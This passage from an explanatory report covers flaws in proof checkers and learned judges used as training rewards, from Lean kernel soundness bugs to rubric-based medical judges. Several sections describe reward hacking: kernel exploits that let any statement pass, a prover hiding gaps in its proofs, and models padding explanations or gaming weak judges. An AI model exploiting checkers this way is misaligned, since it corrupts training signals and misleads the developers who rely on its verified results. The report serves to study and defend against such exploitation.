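The separate process helps protect the kernel from code that interferes with it while it runs. On 22 July, three days before the Collatz proof appeared, Lean (2026) released a fix for a different kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with GPT-5.6 Sol. A malicious program could exploit that bug only by running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator's users. But comparator does not remove bugs from the kernel it uses, and the Collatz bug worked even with comparator, as the Lean (2026) notes for version 4.32.2 confirm. The Lean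 (2026) notes for version 4.33.0 list five confirmed soundness bugs, including the Collatz bug and the one Hulin found. Two of the five bugs affected people who used comparator without another kernel.

**Comparing independent kernels** is the strongest of the four. After the Collatz case, the Lean developers set comparator's website to run nanoda by default, added tests based on the exploit, and made the official kernel check more of its own assumptions. Since Lean 4.35.0, one command can recheck a project with the official kernel and the four others that now come with Lean.

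One of the additional kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it never accepts a contradiction, provided that the underlying set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes of the kind behind the Collatz case. However, the official Lean kernel checked the proof, so the guarantee still depends partly on the software that con-leche is meant to back up.

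Faults can also occur in the software that runs a kernel. The notes for version 4.33.1 describe a memory error that could make the official kernel accept a proof of `False` on computers with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Nanoda was unaffected because it doesn't use Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while Lean programs run. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports another fault outside the kernel, in a function that handles text. To guard against such faults, Breitner had AI translate con-leche into Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation follows the same checking method. De Moura thinks the same bug is very unlikely to exist in both Lean's and Rust's compilers or runtimes.

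None of these defences tests whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so *ProofGate* combines an axiom audit with an attempt to disprove the statement and a score for how well it matches.

### The cost of checking during training

These defences are most useful for a training reward if developers apply them before the model learns to exploit a fault. In the discussion after Rute's summary, one forum user advised every lab that trains provers with reinforcement learning to use the safest available check from the start. Otherwise, a lab may discover the fault only after using much of its computing budget to train on a corrupted reward.

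Thorough checks take longer than the ordinary Lean check, which already slowed training considerably for Milikic and colleagues. But a developer needs to run the thorough check only on proofs that pass the ordinary one, since only those would earn a reward. On hard problems, these are a small minority.

Speed is a bigger obstacle for very large proofs. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. However, de Moura says the current method of exporting a project to external kernels doesn't scale to the largest projects, one of which already has more than 50 million lines of code.

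### How these faults differ from a learned judge's errors

Bugs that let Lean accept an invalid proof are rare. Breitner recalls very few serious ones over many years, followed by a short spike in 2026 when AI models became good at finding them. Each bug is a specific programming mistake. Gopinathan could reduce a supposed disproof of a famous conjecture to a few lines, other people could reproduce the failure, and the developers could fix it and add a test to prevent its return. Rechecking old proofs with the repaired kernel can then identify those that depended on the bug.

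A learned judge's errors are harder to remove. They occur across many kinds of input, and training the judge to correct some of them can make others worse, as happened with the fine-tuned answer verifier that Huang and colleagues tested. Rerunning an improved judge on old work doesn't give developers a definite list of past mistakes, because the improved judge makes mistakes too.

An unpatched kernel bug can do more damage than a typical weakness in a learned judge. A judge that accepts 5% of wrong arguments still rejects most of them, but a model that knows how to exploit a kernel bug like the Collatz one can get any statement accepted. If the model did so in every attempt, true and false statements would earn the same reward.

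There is little evidence so far that AI systems attack the kernel on their own initiative. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. De Moura doesn't say in his postmortem what instructions Kumar gave his model. DeepSeek's prover is a partial exception because nobody asked it to hide gaps in its proofs, though it could do so without intending to cheat.

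Developers could look for this kind of exploitation by mixing statements they know to be false into the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, that is clear evidence of a fault somewhere in the checking process. Finding no such proof is weaker evidence that the process is sound, because a model may use a trick only on certain problems, as DeepSeek's model did on PutnamBench.

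## Learned judges in medicine, science and policy, where no proof checker exists

No program can recheck the answer to a medical question the way a repaired kernel can recheck a proof, so researchers need some other reference to count a judge's errors. Some use a panel of stronger models or human experts. Others build an artificial task in which a program can work out the right answer. Researchers also train judges on formal logic, where labels are reliable, and test whether they improve in other subjects.

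### Training on a rubric

In subjects without a checker, developers often base the reward on a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. A medical rubric might require the answer to list at least three symptoms and advise seeing a doctor. A learned judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share that it marks as met. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2 and the judge accepts the first and third, the reward is 0.7.

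Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. As a reference, they used a panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but they never used its grades as the reward.

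Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria the judge had just started to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members said the answer didn't meet the criterion.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
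| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, but the panel's reward was slightly lower at step 450 than at step 250. Over those steps, the panel's reward fell from 0.38 to 0.36 in medicine, after starting at 0.25, and from 0.36 to 0.35 in science, after starting at 0.30. Under the strong judge, the two rewards rose together. Two larger models trained on the medical questions with the weak judge showed about the same 25-point rise in wrong credits, so the problem wasn't limited to a small model.

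The judges would wrongly credit some criteria even if the model learned nothing. Its answers change between checkpoints, and a judge that sometimes makes this mistake will make it on some of the new answers. The steady rates under the strong judge may therefore be ordinary errors. The rise under the weak judge is better evidence that the model was learning what the judge would accept.

The same pattern appeared in a separate medical test, HealthBench, which consists of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. GPT-4.1 did the grading. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

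Mahmoud and colleagues also had language models sort 53,447 wrong credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer didn't contain. In the other 29%, the answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea but didn't make the required point. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports the second kind of error in other medical tasks and calls it "vacuous credit". The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both.

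### A panel made of learned judges

The panel's three members are also language models, and since a weak and a strong judge failed in the same ways, the panel may well fail in those ways too. A mistake that all three members share with the training judge would never appear in the results.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel's members repeat each other's mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, they are worth about

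k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. Here φ was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimous and wrong. If the three members of the medical panel were equally correlated, they would be worth about 1.7 judges.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21, at which ten judges provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. But the correlation was stronger among the most accurate models, including those from different companies, and Mahmoud and colleagues chose their panel from such models. Switching to another type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of judging model and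 found that the two tended to make the same errors.

Judges can also share errors with the model they are judging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. If the trained model and the panel have both learned the same false claim about a drug, the panel won't flag it.

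As a partial check, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several graders with human expert labels on about 3,200 criteria each in medicine and science. They used a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The strong training judge scored 80 in both, the same as the panel, so the expert labels give no reason to assume that the panel was right when the two disagreed.

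Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates of wrong credit a lower bound, because a credit counted as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it. This is true only if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. If the members share an overly strict reading of some criteria, the true rates could be lower.

They also propose a warning sign that needs no judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program then calculates how much less likely the model would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what rubrics usually ask for. Under the weak judge, it stopped shrinking around the time the panel's reward peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. However, it measures only how well the model has learned to follow rubrics, so it can't reveal a bad rubric.

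### When the rubric is the problem

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward a worse answer, much as Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't.

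The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics may explain much of this. About 90% of their weight went to rewarding an answer for containing something, and only 9% to penalising errors or unwanted content. Listing facts that a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and made more false claims.

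The comparison without a rubric may have exaggerated the decline, because its instructions were to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. On HealthBench questions the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. All these ratings come from language models, so they don't show which answers a doctor would prefer.

### A task with an exact answer

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) avoided the need for a panel in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by building a task that a program can grade exactly. The study's policies are access-control rules, not public policy, and they determine whether an AI agent may use a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the message contains credentials. There are 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can check them all.

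The model is given the rules, a request and the decision to allow or block it, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision and no others. Suppose a rule blocks any message that sends credentials to a public website. If a message contains credentials and is addressed to a public website, those two features together are enough to block it, whatever its other eight features are, but neither is enough alone. Arunkumar and colleagues call such a set of features a minimal sufficient reason, and their program finds every such set for each request.

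The exact score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers (using the reason it covers best):

score = 2PR / (P + R),

minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In one case, three of the eight features that the model cited were relevant, and they covered a whole reason. So P = 3/8, R = 1 and the score is 0.55. A faulty judge that checked only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision gave the same explanation 1.00, because adding irrelevant features never makes a sufficient set insufficient.

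### Testing judges before training

Arunkumar and colleagues built several judges, each with one known flaw, and tested them on prepared explanations whose exact scores they knew. They measured each judge's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations (a tie counts as half), and its bias, which is whether its scores are too high or too low on average.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each judge for 150 steps. The model's exact score before this training was 0.73. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

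| Judge | Selection error | Bias | Exact score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Treats similar features as the same | 0.04 | High | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.07 | Low | 0.88, 0.84 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.08 | Low | 0.82 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | 0.09 | Low | 0.87 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.19 | Low | 0.68, 0.65 |
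| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.19 | High | 0.69 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.21 | High | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Misreads 30% of features | 0.35 | Low | 0.64 |
| Checks only the stated decision | 0.45 | High | 0.71 |

Training improved the model with every judge whose selection error was below 0.1 and made it worse with every judge whose error was higher. With the two judges that failed to detect irrelevant citations, the model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. It learned almost nothing from the judge that checked only the decision. Nearly every attempt stated the decision correctly and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no update.

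This is a less impressive prediction than it looks, because the selection errors in the table come from an audit done after these runs. The audit doesn't use the trained models, though, and a similar one done before training gave close results for the judges it covered. Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula to the runs:

loss in exact score ≈ β × selection error × share of steps that produced an update,

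with β = 1.81 for judges that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first run with the judge that checked only whether the cited features were enough, this gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 ≈ 0.21. The actual loss, compared with training on the exact judge, was 0.20.

The formula's real test was a second set of runs with different software and a second model family. It predicted that the same judge would cause a loss of 0.31 points, but the loss was only 0.08. The formula predicted the direction of the effect better than its size. That judge did some harm in all ten new comparisons, clearly so in seven, and the judge that ignored irrelevant citations did even more harm. Judges that misread 15% of features had been very harmful in the first set but now caused a loss of less than 0.02 points. The audit was therefore useful for spotting judges that a model could exploit by padding,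 but not for estimating how much damage they would do.

The weak judge in the rubric study was also too generous. In science, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of all criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%, judged by the panel's standard.

The language-model judge, Claude Haiku, passed the audit and did no measurable harm. This is limited reassurance about judges in medicine, because it was a single run and the judge's task was easy. It only had to identify the features that the explanation mentioned, and a program calculated the rest. The audit also requires pairs of answers whose correct order is known, and in medicine experts would have to supply those pairs.

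Even an exact score depends on what people decide to measure. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on five real access-control policies that none of the models had trained on. The model that had learned to pad cited almost every relevant feature but also many irrelevant ones. It still had the highest average score, 0.78 compared with 0.73 for the untrained model, though the difference was within the margin of error. The chosen formula didn't penalise padding enough to reveal it in that test.

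### Formal labels on other kinds of reasoning

If people can't label enough answers in a subject, a judge might still learn to assess reasoning there by training on formal logic. LeanPRM's judges were trained on steps labelled by Lean but tested only on mathematics. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang et al., 2025) tested its method, FoVer, on a wider range of reasoning.

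FoVer's training data consists of 40,000 steps from logic problems and school-level mathematics, half of them wrong. The steps are already in formal notation, so there is no translation to introduce errors. The proof assistant Isabelle checks the mathematics, and a solver called Z3 checks the logic. To check the step "A implies B, and A is true, so B is true", Z3 searches for a situation in which both premises are true and B is false, and finds none, so the step is valid. If the step had concluded C instead, Z3 would find a situation in which both premises are true and C is false, and the label would be "incorrect".

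Kamoi and colleagues trained process reward models on these labels and then used the models to judge solutions in ordinary language. For each question, the reward model chose the solution it rated best out of seven. The table shows how often the chosen solution was correct in three areas that FoVer's data doesn't cover.

| Reward model | Whether one sentence follows from another | Exam questions without mathematics | Puzzles about time, tracking and sorting |
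|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 47.8% | 56.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with FoVer | 55.6% | 54.8% | 80.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 58.4% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with FoVer | 58.4% | 60.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with PRM800K | 56.4% | 62.0% | 67.1% |

FoVer helped Llama a lot in two of the three areas but helped Qwen little or not at all. The exam questions come closest to medicine and science because they test knowledge of many subjects. On these questions, FoVer made Llama slightly worse and Qwen slightly better, but with a sample of 250 questions, both differences could be due to chance. The Qwen model trained on human labels from PRM800K did best on them, even though those labels cover only mathematics.

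Training on formal labels also made the model stricter. In one solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which did not affect the answer. The Llama model scored this step 1.00 before FoVer training and 0.68 after.

A more basic limit is that these labels mark whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether the premises are true. "All infections respond to antibiotics, this patient has an infection, so antibiotics will help" is a valid inference from a false premise, since antibiotics don't work on viruses. A judge trained only on logic could accept it. FoVer's tests also used only problems with one correct answer, so they provide little evidence about open-ended medical advice.

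### Explanations that match the checker only on the inside

A checker's verdicts can also help train a model that explains its answers. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) had small models write an explanation followed by a short claim, such as whether Lean accepts a certain proof. They trained the models so that a simple classifier could predict the checker's verdict from the models' internal activations over the words of the explanation. Information that a classifier can extract from activations is called decodable.

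The classifier was 100% accurate on short Lean proofs, compared with about 50% without this training. Ananthula and Kumarappan then paired valid proofs with explanations of why they fail, and invalid proofs with explanations of why they work. The classifier's output matched the explanation every time and the proof's actual validity only 1% of the time. The activations therefore encoded the verdict implied by the explanation, whether or not it was correct.

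The gap was clearest with computer programs, where the model had to explain a program and label its properties, such as how quickly its running time grows with input length. The classifier recovered the right labels 98.6% of the time on average. For a program that sorts a list, the model labelled everything correctly, including a running time that grows with the square of the list's length, but its explanation read "Computes the sum of a list with a single pass". In a follow-up test, only about 18% of the explanations gave the right growth rate, which is worse than guessing among three options.

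The training data partly explains this failure, because it deliberately paired programs with explanations of other programs. Giving the classifier's part of the training up to 10,000 times more weight didn't improve the text. That part acts on the activations and not on the choice of words. The models were small and old, and Ananthula and Kumarappan didn't test whether the explanations reflected how the model had reached its answers. They use "unfaithful" to mean only that the explanation and the labels describe different programs.

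One proposal is to use reinforcement learning to reward what the model writes. This is practical where a program can check the written claims. In medicine, a learned judge would have to assess them, which would bring back the problems seen in the rubric study.

### How far the argument from mathematics reaches

Most of the evidence for distrusting learned judges in medicine and science comes from mathematics, where exact checks have exposed judges' errors and shown that models learn to exploit those errors. Judges of medical answers are the same kind of model, and often the same models, so they probably make at least as many errors on vaguer questions.

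Error rates from mathematics can't simply carry over to medicine, because mathematics has an agreed standard of correctness. Mathematicians may argue about how much detail a proof needs, but they rarely disagree for long about whether a theorem follows from the axioms. Doctors disagree more often about what makes a good answer. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 rubric decisions and found their agreement "substantial but non-uniform". *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) notes that 94.1% of cases had only two graders, so most disagreements are ties with no majority to settle them. If two doctors disagree about whether an answer gives enough warning, a learned judge that agrees with one of them hasn't clearly made a mistake.

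The argument is strongest for criteria about what an answer contains. If a rubric asks for a treatment and the reason for it, a judge that marks the criterion as met when the answer gives only the treatment is wrong by any standard. About a third of the wrong credits in the rubric study were for answers with a missing part like this. The argument is weaker for judgments of overall quality, such as whether a complete answer with some errors is better than a short, accurate one. It is weaker still in public policy, where people also disagree about the goals.

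In medicine and science, clinical trials and experiments can show that a claim is false even if the learned judges accept it. But trials take far too long to score thousands of answers during training. Expert grading is faster, though the experts in the rubric study labeled answers from older GPT-4 models, not from the models the study trained. Expert grades on answers from late in training would show more directly whether the panel of judges had missed something.
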